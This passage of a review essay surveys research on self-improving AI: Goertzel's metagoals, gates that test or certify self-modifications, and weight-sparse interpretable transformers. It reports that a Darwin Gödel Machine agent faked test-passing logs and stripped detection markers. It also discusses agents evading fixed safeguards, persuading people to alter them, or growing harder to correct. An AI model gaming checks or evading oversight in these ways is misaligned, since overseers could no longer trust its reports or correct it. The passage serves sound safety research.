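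When a reader asked how the design relates to the Gödel machine, Goertzel replied that the Gödel machine is obviously infeasible. He said his own design could take an equally rigorous and infeasible form, or it could use heuristic search, which finds good programs by rules of thumb but doesn't guarantee the best one. But he did not know how strong the assumptions about the heuristics would have to be for anyone to prove interesting theorems about them "without hideously complex proofs". So the version that needs little computation may be hard to prove anything about.

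Another reader said the first thing to prove was that such a system would not wirehead itself, that is, tamper with its own measure of success. Goertzel answered that it could do so only by changing the architecture or the goal evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would be enough. But even with every fixed part intact, the system could install a program with terrible results, because a search that picks the highest score out of thousands of candidates tends to favour programs that the predictor overrates.

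Goertzel acknowledged that most of the design's difficulty lies in the goal evaluator. An evaluator with the same architecture as the system needs an evaluator of its own (the "Chinese grandparent"), and the series has to end in something with a different architecture, such as a person or hard-wired code. The evaluator also has to update the goals as the world changes while preserving their spirit, which he considered the really hard problem.

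### Goertzel's later doubts

Ten years later his expectations were more mixed. Goertzel (2020) considers a system whose goal includes improving that goal in keeping with its spirit, which produces a series of goals G, G₁, G₂ and so on. He suggests that the series may converge, so that later rewrites would change the goal very little. But the early changes can be large, and he knew of no reason to think that a system starting from human-like goals would avoid radical drift before its goals settled.

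In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects the main features of his earlier design when applied to systems at or above human level. He has a "strong feeling" that immutable components, guardrails, one AI guarding another, and several AIs watching each other will all fail. He argues that the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that a system that deals with people can also ask, bribe or bargain with them to change what it cannot change itself. He thinks guardians help only if they have the right motives themselves.

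This is an opinion rather than a result, but it directly challenges the assumptions of the 2010 conjecture. A proof that assumes nobody tampers with the hardware is of little use if the system can persuade someone to do so.

### Metagoals

Goertzel's replacement is a metagoal, a goal about how the system's goals may change. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on the metagoal. If the metagoal took 10 percent of the computation and contributed nothing to capability, the overhead would be a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Goertzel gives no figure for the share but warns that if it is too small, the metagoal may be too weak to counter drift.

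He bases one family of metagoals on the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that moves any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, and the theorem states that applying it repeatedly leads to a single fixed point from any start. The metagoal requires each change of goals to be smaller than the one before by a factor *c* below 1, where *d* measures the distance between two sets of goals and *N* is the time between comparisons:

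$$d(G(t+N),\, G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\, G(t-N))$$

With *c* = 0.5, a first change of 8 units can lead to further changes of at most 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total stays below 16. With *c* = 0.9, the total could approach 80. Random events keep disturbing the goals, so Goertzel expects the goals to settle into small, continuing changes.

He then argues that the metagoal makes the evolution of the whole system a contraction on average. This looks wrong, because a contraction would bring the goals of any two systems closer together. Two systems that never change their goals satisfy the metagoal perfectly, but their goals stay equally far apart. A true contraction would also be undesirable, because it would lead to the same final goals whatever goals the system started with. The shrinking changes alone are enough to support the weaker conclusion that the goals settle within a limited distance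 of where they started.

In the more flexible versions, the system may also revise the metagoal and the distance measure. Goertzel requires these revisions to shrink as well, and judges each new measure by the old one. Otherwise, a system could change its goals by any amount and adopt a measure that makes the change look small. He still lists several ways the approach could fail, including rare events that cause huge shifts and self-modifications that gradually weaken the metagoal's influence.

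The Schauder version instead lets goals change by at most *k* per interval. This prevents sudden jumps, but over a hundred intervals the goals could still move by up to 100*k*. Schauder's theorem states that a continuous rule mapping a suitable set into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. For a self-modifying system, the conditions mean roughly that small changes in goals cause small changes in typical behaviour, that a blend of two workable versions of the system also works, and that the system stays within a bounded range of possibilities, for example because its hardware is limited.

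In the contraction method, the system simply repeats the step. Schauder's theorem provides no such procedure, so the system has to search for a configuration that is nearly stable. A basic method divides the possibilities into a grid and checks each point. If 3 numbers describe the system and each has 10 possible values, there are 1,000 points, and with 100 numbers there are 10^100 points. Goertzel concedes that the general method is close to intractable, and suggests training a model to predict which regions are worth searching. The system still has to check each final candidate directly by working out how a modified version of itself would behave over a long period.

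He associates this method with "rich-resources minds", which have enough computation to simulate many variants of themselves in different environments. He doesn't expect the first AGIs to have that much. By contrast, he guesses that a human-level AGI would often find it fairly easy to keep the changes to its goals shrinking, because this mostly requires comparing its present goals with its past ones. These comparisons of difficulty are intuitions, and the paper's proofs are sketches.

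Goertzel therefore suggests a hybrid that allows flexible evolution when resources permit and falls back on goal stability when they do not. But the hybrid would also loosen its protective limits when the system's goals were badly unmet, and could drop those limits when the system's survival or growth seemed infeasible.

### Small errors in a self-modifying agent

Limits on self-modification may protect performance too. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. The agent earns between 0 and 1 units of utility per step, and utility one step later counts γ times as much, so its expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues had already shown that self-modification does not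 harm a perfectly rational agent of this kind.

Tětek and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agent makes choices that, judged from the start, fall short of the best possible by at most a small amount ε. They prove that the expected loss at step *t*, judged from that step, can reach

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is that discounting makes a large loss far in the future look tiny from the start, so an agent that tolerates tiny losses may install a successor that eventually behaves terribly. With γ = 0.99, the maximum utility is 100. An error of ε = 1 can grow to about 2.7 after 100 steps and 10 after 230, and after about 460 the agent may lose everything. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of the same 1 percent of the maximum, the agent may lose everything after about 44 steps. Tětek and colleagues construct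 an agent whose error comes within a factor γ of the bound.

Other flaws do not compound in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the environment or the wrong discount factor, self-modification does not increase the worst-case loss.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot modify themselves keep their loss from imperfect choices within ε, but this holds only if the fixed policy is nearly optimal in every situation, not just at the start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a fixed policy that acts well for 460 steps and badly ever after also looks nearly optimal from the start, yet it deteriorates just as much as a self-modifying agent. Holding the agent to near-optimality at every step is what protects its performance.

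GOLEM's metaprogram is supposed to do that, since it can keep re-evaluating the operating program against the same goal. If every choice came within ε of the best available at that moment, the loss would never exceed ε. An unrestricted system might then need more computation than GOLEM to reach the same long-run performance, which would put the overhead below 1. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Tětek and colleagues do not model such a supervisor. Their results describe the worst case, for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself and no people to correct it. They also suspect that in a complex environment a limited ability to self-modify can become almost unlimited over time, which would weaken the protection for the same reasons Goertzel came to doubt fixed parts.

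The overhead also depends on how freely the unrestricted system would change itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved version threatens the original just as superhuman AI threatens people. If so, the unrestricted system would reject many promising changes, and GOLEM would be at less of a disadvantage.

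## Self-improving agents that test each change instead of proving it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run software. A new tool, such as a better way to search code, may help the agent or confuse it, depending on the underlying model and the tasks. Nobody knows how to prove which will happen. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the proof requirement from Schmidhuber's design and had their agent test each change to its own code on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks.

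### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change. In each iteration, the machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, and the parent writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts some benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

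So the gate is loose. A low score does not keep an agent out of the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has, the chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth, so the machine picks the weaker agent about a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the machine is about equally likely to pick either. Continuing to pick weak agents sometimes was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

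After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. When the starting agent wrote all the modifications, the best score was 39.0 percent, and without the archive it was 23.0 percent. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on a subset of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best agent scored about seven points lower on the full set. Some drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

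The improvements were not just luck, though, because they carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the SWE-bench run, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. A weakness of the set-up is that the model proposing improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that agents had memorised the answers and found none.

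A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the two weaker variants. Most of the money probably went on testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents worked well enough to attempt that many, for a total of roughly $14,000. That total excludes the extra 140 tasks that the machine gave to the strongest candidates. As with GOLEM, only part of this spending counts as overhead. The better agents also needed more inference compute than the starting agent, partly because one of their improvements was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

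The agents ran in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, with a strict time limit on each run and limited network access. They could change only their own Python code, and people monitored the changes. The archive recorded each agent's ancestry. These measures probably add little computation, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much. They found no harmful behaviour in the generated agents.

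### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that reads the failure logs and decides what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The original machine could get better at improving itself by getting better at coding, because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not become a better programmer.

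The new system improved on several kinds of task. In five runs, its median score at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710 on tasks it had not seen, compared with 0.630 for a human-designed reviewer. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the gain is exaggerated. In designing rewards for a simulated robot, the system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. In coding, it did about as well as its predecessor.

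The ability to improve also carried over to a new subject. Given 50 iterations, the meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced graders for olympiad mathematics with a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent produced graders that scored 0. The evolved meta agents had built themselves a performance tracker and a lasting memory of what had worked.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents for new versions. GOLEM similarly uses a fixed evaluator to test a changing system. Zhang and colleagues think this restriction helps safety and stability but limits self-improvement, and they suggest letting future versions change these parts too. They ran the agents in isolated containers without general network access and limited the agents' time, memory and computation.

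### Accepting a change only on statistical evidence

Both systems take a measured score more or less at face value. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method, the Statistical Gödel Machine, which adopts a new version only when a statistical test shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that it is better than the current one.

The gate runs both versions with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, and records the difference in score for each pair. It then subtracts a margin for luck from the average difference and accepts the change only if the result is above zero. One way to set the margin is Hoeffding's inequality:

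$$\text{margin} = (b - a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest possible differences, *n* is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted risk of approving a change that does not help. The inequality requires only that the differences are independent and stay between *a* and *b*.

Most of the experiments change the settings of ordinary training runs, so they don't test the gate on a capable self-modifying agent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the gate rejected nine rounds of proposals and accepted one. The accepted change raised accuracy from 56.05 to 61.56 percent across 30 seeds. On ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures, one change looked 2.9 points better in a short trial with 4 seeds and 50 passes through the data. In a longer trial, with 12 seeds and 120 passes, it was 4.03 points worse, and the gate rejected it. Rejecting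 this harmful change took 2,880 passes in total, compared with 400 for the short trial, because each trial trains both versions for each seed.

The gate also worked as intended on two simulated control tasks. It rejected all eight proposals for an agent that already scored 493 out of 500, and it accepted a proposal that raised the average score in a lunar landing game by 513 points.

That second result shows a problem with the method. Wu and colleagues set the largest possible difference in the landing game at 600 points, but one seed gained 1,345. Their reported figures suggest that the gate caps larger differences at the limit. If so, it certifies that the average of the capped differences is positive, which can be true even when the true average is negative. For example, a change might gain 1 point in 90 percent of runs and lose 50 points in the rest. With a limit of 1 point, the capped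 average is a gain of 0.8, but the true average is a loss of 4.1.

### The price of certainty

If the differences can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then *b* − *a* is 2. For a measured gain of ε to exceed the margin, the number of trials has to be at least

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

To certify a gain of ε = 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy, with a 5 percent risk of error, the gate needs 2 × 3.0 / 0.02², or about 15,000 trials. Halving ε to 0.01 quadruples this to about 60,000. A change whose true gain is exactly ε still passes only about half the time, because its measured gain falls below ε about as often as above it.

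A self-improving system proposes many changes, and a 5 percent risk on each adds up quickly. If 100 useless changes each have a 5 percent chance of passing, about five will. The simplest remedy is to divide a total error budget of 0.05 equally among all the changes the system will test:

| Changes tested | Allowed risk per change | Trials per change | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
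| 10 | 0.005 | 26,500 | 265,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 49,500 | 49.5 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of changes adds only about 11,500 trials per change, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the risk. The total number of trials still rises slightly faster than the number of changes.

An equal split requires the developer to know the number of changes in advance. Wu and colleagues instead give the *t*-th change a share proportional to 1/*t*. With 100 planned changes, the first needs about 23,000 trials and the last about 46,000. They also propose spending the budget only on changes that do well enough in a short trial to reach the long one. In a test with an artificial gain of 4 points, this version certified the gain on its first attempt, while the ordinary schedule never did.

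These numbers can be applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one SWE-bench task costs about $5.80. Certifying a two-point gain for each of its 80 changes, with a total risk of 5 percent, would take about 37,000 trials per change and cost about $17 million, nearly 800 times what the run actually cost. About 160 trials would be enough to certify the 30-point gap between the first and the best agent, but they would not show that every small step along the way was an improvement.

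Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread in the differences, so a test that measures the actual spread can need fewer trials. Wu and colleagues describe one alternative, the empirical Bernstein bound. If two agents get different results on only a tenth of the tasks, this bound certifies the two-point gain with about 4,100 trials instead of 15,000. Knowing that the differences fall within a narrow range also reduces the number of trials needed. The 30 seeds in the CIFAR-100 experiment would be enough for a single test at a risk of 0.1 if no difference could exceed about 14 points. Without such a limit, the same test would need about 1,500 seeds, and each seed requires training two networks.

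Wu and colleagues also offer a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each trial that the new version is better. The test accepts the change once the money reaches 1/δ, which is 20 units when δ is 0.05. A useless change rarely reaches that threshold. However, in their published algorithm the money carries over from one change to the next, so winnings from a good change could help a bad one pass. A developer would need to reset the money to one unit for each change and give each change its own share of the error budget.

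### How much an agent may change

Testing each change can also fail even when every test looks convincing. Suppose an agent learns to sort points on a line into two classes with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit to its 20 training examples. At degree 19 it can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

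Wang, Dorchen and Jin generalise this example in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). They measure the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. They then consider all the predictors an agent could reach by modifying itself. A fixed number of examples can guarantee a nearly optimal choice from this collection, whatever the data look like, if and only if the collection has bounded capacity.

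The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, and that the error on each example is bounded. It also assumes that the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, unless the analysis defines the combined collection. The theorem concerns the amount of data and does not cover computing time.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and the new predictors must belong to a collection whose capacity the developers capped before seeing those data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which limits how many changes the gate can accept. For example, if the error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error within the cap is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

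The same validation data can test any number of changes because the guarantee covers the whole capped collection at once, whereas the gate of Wu and colleagues needs new trials for every change. But the amount of data needed grows with the capacity cap K. It is about (K + ln(1/δ))/ε², leaving out a constant factor, so a cap of 1,000 and a precision ε of 0.01 require about 10 million examples.

Enforcing the cap need not take much computation. Limiting the length of an agent's code would be enough, because there are only finitely many programs of a given length. If the code may take up at most 100 kilobytes and the agent cannot alter anything else, such as the language model it calls, the VC dimension is at most 800,000. However, this bound is far too loose to be useful with a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. The theorem also covers the worst possible data, so an agent that exceeds the cap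 may still learn well in practice, but without this kind of guarantee.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may gain by weakening the gate, the rule that limits it, so the gate must be immutable, enforced from outside the agent, or protected by another gate.

### Bounded risk and unbounded benefit

The gates described so far measure performance. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates meant to distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. Each gate is a classifier that accepts a proposed change if the features it examines resemble those of safe changes. At step *n*, it accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate.

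Scrivens asks for two things. The sum of δₙ over all steps must be finite, which bounds the total risk however long the system runs. The sum of TPRₙ must be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting good changes. His main theorem shows that a classifier cannot meet both conditions under these assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any features that a safe change can have, an unsafe one can have too, and no features favour safety too strongly.
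- The distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same over time. An extension allows some variation at the price of stricter conditions.
- The chance of accepting an unsafe change falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some *p* above 1.
- The system's parameters vary continuously, so the theorem may not cover changes from a fixed list.

The proof rests on an inequality that ties the two probabilities together, with constants *C* and β that depend on how much the distributions overlap, where β is below 1:

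$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

Suppose δₙ is 1/n² and β is 0.75. Then TPRₙ is at most *C*/n^1.5, and its sum over infinitely many steps is at most about 2.6 *C*. The gate becomes so strict that it accepts almost no changes.

The theorem has an exception, because a classifier may satisfy both conditions if the risk falls just slowly enough, for example as 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens therefore also calculates the most safe changes that a classifier can accept in a fixed number of steps. He assumes bell-shaped distributions whose centres are one standard deviation apart and a total risk budget of 1. Over a million steps, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes if all the proposals are safe. He assumes that a verifier that never approves an unsafe change would approve half of the safe ones, or 500,000.

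This gap depends heavily on how well the features separate the two kinds of change. If the centres were five standard deviations apart, the same formula predicts that the classifier would accept about 600,000 changes, more than the verifier would. In three physical systems, Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091, for which the formula predicts fewer than two accepted changes.

More testing might increase the separation. If the overlap comes from independent noise in the tests, repeating a test with a separation of 1 25 times gives a separation of 5. Approving half of the safe changes with a risk budget of 1 would take about 23 repetitions per change over a million steps and about 50 over a trillion. The overhead per change would grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the distributions of test results stay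 fixed, and repetition changes them. But repetition does not help if an unsafe change behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere.

Scrivens's own solution is a verifier that accepts a change only if it moves the parameters less than a certain distance from a version already known to be safe. The distance is that version's safety margin divided by an upper limit on how quickly behaviour can change as the parameters move. Checking it takes a single calculation over the parameters, which needs almost no computation. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 changes within the distance met the safety criterion, and the estimated true positive rate was 0.352. The criterion required the model's error in predicting text to stay below a set limit, which measures competence more than safety. The limit on how quickly behaviour changes was also an estimate, with a safety factor of five,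 so the test does not prove that the risk is zero.

The verifier also satisfies the condition of unbounded benefit rather easily, because the condition depends on the number of accepted changes, not on how much they help. A system could make small changes around the same safe starting point forever and gain very little. To go further, it needs a new starting point, and someone has to verify that one too.

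### What a passing score leaves open

A change that raises a benchmark score can make a system less safe, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. One of its agents wrote a fake log that showed unit tests passing when it had never run them, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system. The researchers then rewarded agents for not falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected such claims with special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to. The researchers caught this because the archive kept a record of every change. Hiding the detection code from the agents made such cheating less common.

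A capable system could cheat more subtly. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is a similar result about safety checkers.

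A time limit defeats this particular trick. If the gate tests each of 100 candidates for up to a million steps, a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself cannot finish within its million steps and scores zero. The gate can then find every improvement in the time-limited score with at most 101 test runs, one of them for the current version, plus the work of generating the candidates.

But that score can rise while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a program that solves all its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. With ten tasks, it starts with a score of 0. Each update makes it solve one task in time and give up on another. Every update is accepted because it raises the score, but after five updates the program scores 5 and can solve only five tasks instead of ten. Moser and colleagues propose occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.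 If one evaluation in ten has a time limit ten times as long, testing takes at most 1.9 times as much computation.

Developers could put safety tests in the benchmark, but rare failures take many trials to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one case in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one case in a million, they need about 3 million. Repeating the tests after every change would multiply the computation, and the results would apply only to situations like those tested.

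The tests would also cover only the present version of the agent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent can behave well on every test while becoming harder to correct. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually give less weight to the corrections. Its scores would keep rising, and the change would show only when someone tried to correct it. Wang and colleagues support this mainly by argument, along with a small synthetic study. They suggest giving the agent a batch of corrections after it modifies itself and measuring how far its behaviour shifts. They also suggest reserving part of its capacity for future corrections. The measurement would add computation at each check, and the reserved capacity would be unavailable for ordinary tasks.

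## Weight-sparse transformers, networks built to be readable

If people could understand how an AI system's network reaches its answers, they might find a dangerous mechanism before any test triggered it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Most researchers in this field try to untangle networks that have already been trained. In 2025 a group at OpenAI tried to train networks that are less tangled from the start.

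In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced up to 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero. This made the networks much easier to read, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of comparable capability.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and update these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of neurons transforms the numbers at each token separately. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and becomes active if the sum is high enough. In an ordinary network, which researchers call dense, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others.

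Most neurons in a neural network respond to many unrelated things, so people can't label each neuron with one concept and follow the reasoning from one to the next. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several of them.

A network with only two numbers to represent three concepts can assign each concept an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer measures how far the current pair of numbers points along that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, the measurement is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two. The network can discard negative values, so two numbers can represent three concepts without error when one is present at a time. But if the first two concepts occur together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1,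 so the scheme works well only when few concepts are present at once.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured this kind of mixing in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only 8 could be active at any token, so most neurons came to stand for something specific. They then trained a dense block of neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

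On this view, a dense network approximates a much larger and tidier one. Removing connections should therefore make a network easier for people to read, but the network should also need to be bigger to do the same work.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues used a design close to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and trained it on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about 1 in 1,000 weights, or about 4,200 of the 4.2 million in a matrix linking 2,048 inputs to 2,048 outputs. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

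Because the network has so few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up weights needed elsewhere. Sparsity therefore favours one concept per neuron.

To check whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One is to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, called a circuit. They froze every other part at its average activation, so it no longer carried information about the input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between its parts.

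At equal loss on general Python code, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when Gao and colleagues froze the few parts in its circuit and left the rest of the network running.

### Closing a string in nine connections

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node here is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. The circuit works in two steps:

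1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one, so it records the type.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head copies the type to the place where the string has to end. In an attention head, each earlier token has a key and a value, the current token has a query, and the head copies the values of the tokens whose keys best match the query. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The head therefore ignores the words inside the string and copies the type of the opening quote, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

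Together, the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether one or two closing brackets should follow a list. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar capability, whose circuits nobody had read.

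Interpreting these networks also takes researcher time and computation. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. To find the circuits, they ran the pruning search 256 times for every combination of model and task, or 5,120 times for one model across all 20 tasks.

### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues do not break down their estimate, but their appendix on computing systems describes two sources of the extra computation, and superposition suggests a third.

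The first source is hardware. AI chips are fast at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units and about 60 trillion on everything else. The nonzero weights of a sparse network are scattered, so they don't form solid blocks. A developer can store the zeros and multiply them too, but if only 0.1 percent of the weights are nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted. The alternative is to skip the zeros and use the slower units, which Gao and colleagues found faster only when less than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero. If the time on the slower units is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, skipping the zeros would make a network with 0.1 percent nonzero weights run about ten times faster, which recovers only a small part of the thousandfold waste. A chip built for sparse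 networks would need extra wiring to route each weight separately, so Gao and colleagues think it could never match the density of computation on chips built for solid blocks.

Training adds further computation. To decide which weights to keep, the training program calculates an update for every weight, including those currently at zero. This requires multiplying two dense matrices, so faster methods for sparse matrices don't help. The program also stores running averages for every weight, and training got worse when Gao and colleagues discarded most of them. Many neurons stopped contributing anything, and the dense early phase of training would take a lot of computation at a larger scale. These problems look easier to solve. In some experiments, a much shorter dense phase led to a similar final loss. Gao and colleagues chose not to rebuild their software around such savings because that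 would have slowed their research.

The third source of overhead is the loss of weight sharing. If a dense network reuses its weights for many concepts, a network that can't do this needs more neurons to represent the same concepts. This part of the overhead would remain even on perfect hardware. The appendix doesn't discuss it, and the paper doesn't estimate its size.

The hardware problem and the loss of sharing raise inference compute, but the training problems do not. So even with a perfect training method, every use of the network would still take extra compute.

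### Bigger sparse networks

In a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed instead, a larger network has smaller circuits and is more capable, because there are more possible places for its connections. Gao and colleagues say this improves the Pareto frontier between capability and interpretability.

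That frontier does not account for computation. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of entries in its matrices, and the computation grows just as fast if the chip also multiplies the zeros. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using more computation. Gao and colleagues also had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

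*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concludes that such networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. In a post with the same title, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) describes the more modest aim of building one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 to learn how such systems work. At the present overhead, that would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

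Restricting activations instead of weights requires far less computation. The children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues reached the same loss as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Based on the number of weights in each layer, including attention weights, it needs about 6 times as many multiplications as the dense model, or about 3 times as many if the computer skips silent neurons when calculating the layer's output. To score readability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a neuron from text that activates it, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for the dense one, compared with 50 percent for chance.

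But the gain is also smaller. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note from the OpenAI project, sparse activations ensure that each concept is rarely active but don't limit how many other concepts it connects to. Another risk is that concepts stay hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2022 attempt in which a new activation function made neurons specialise, but the network kept other concepts in activations too small to notice and amplified them again in a later step. Korznikov and colleagues set the weaker activations to exactly zero, which prevents concepts from being hidden in this way.

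### Leaving the working model dense

A developer can also keep using an efficient dense model and put the extra computation into analysing it. The analysis need not be repeated each time the model is used, unless the developer wants to monitor the model as it runs.

Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with simple maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. Training rewarded the pair when a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. They then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and sent the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker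 effect.

Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. Bridges still require training a sparse model, so matching everything a frontier model can do would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

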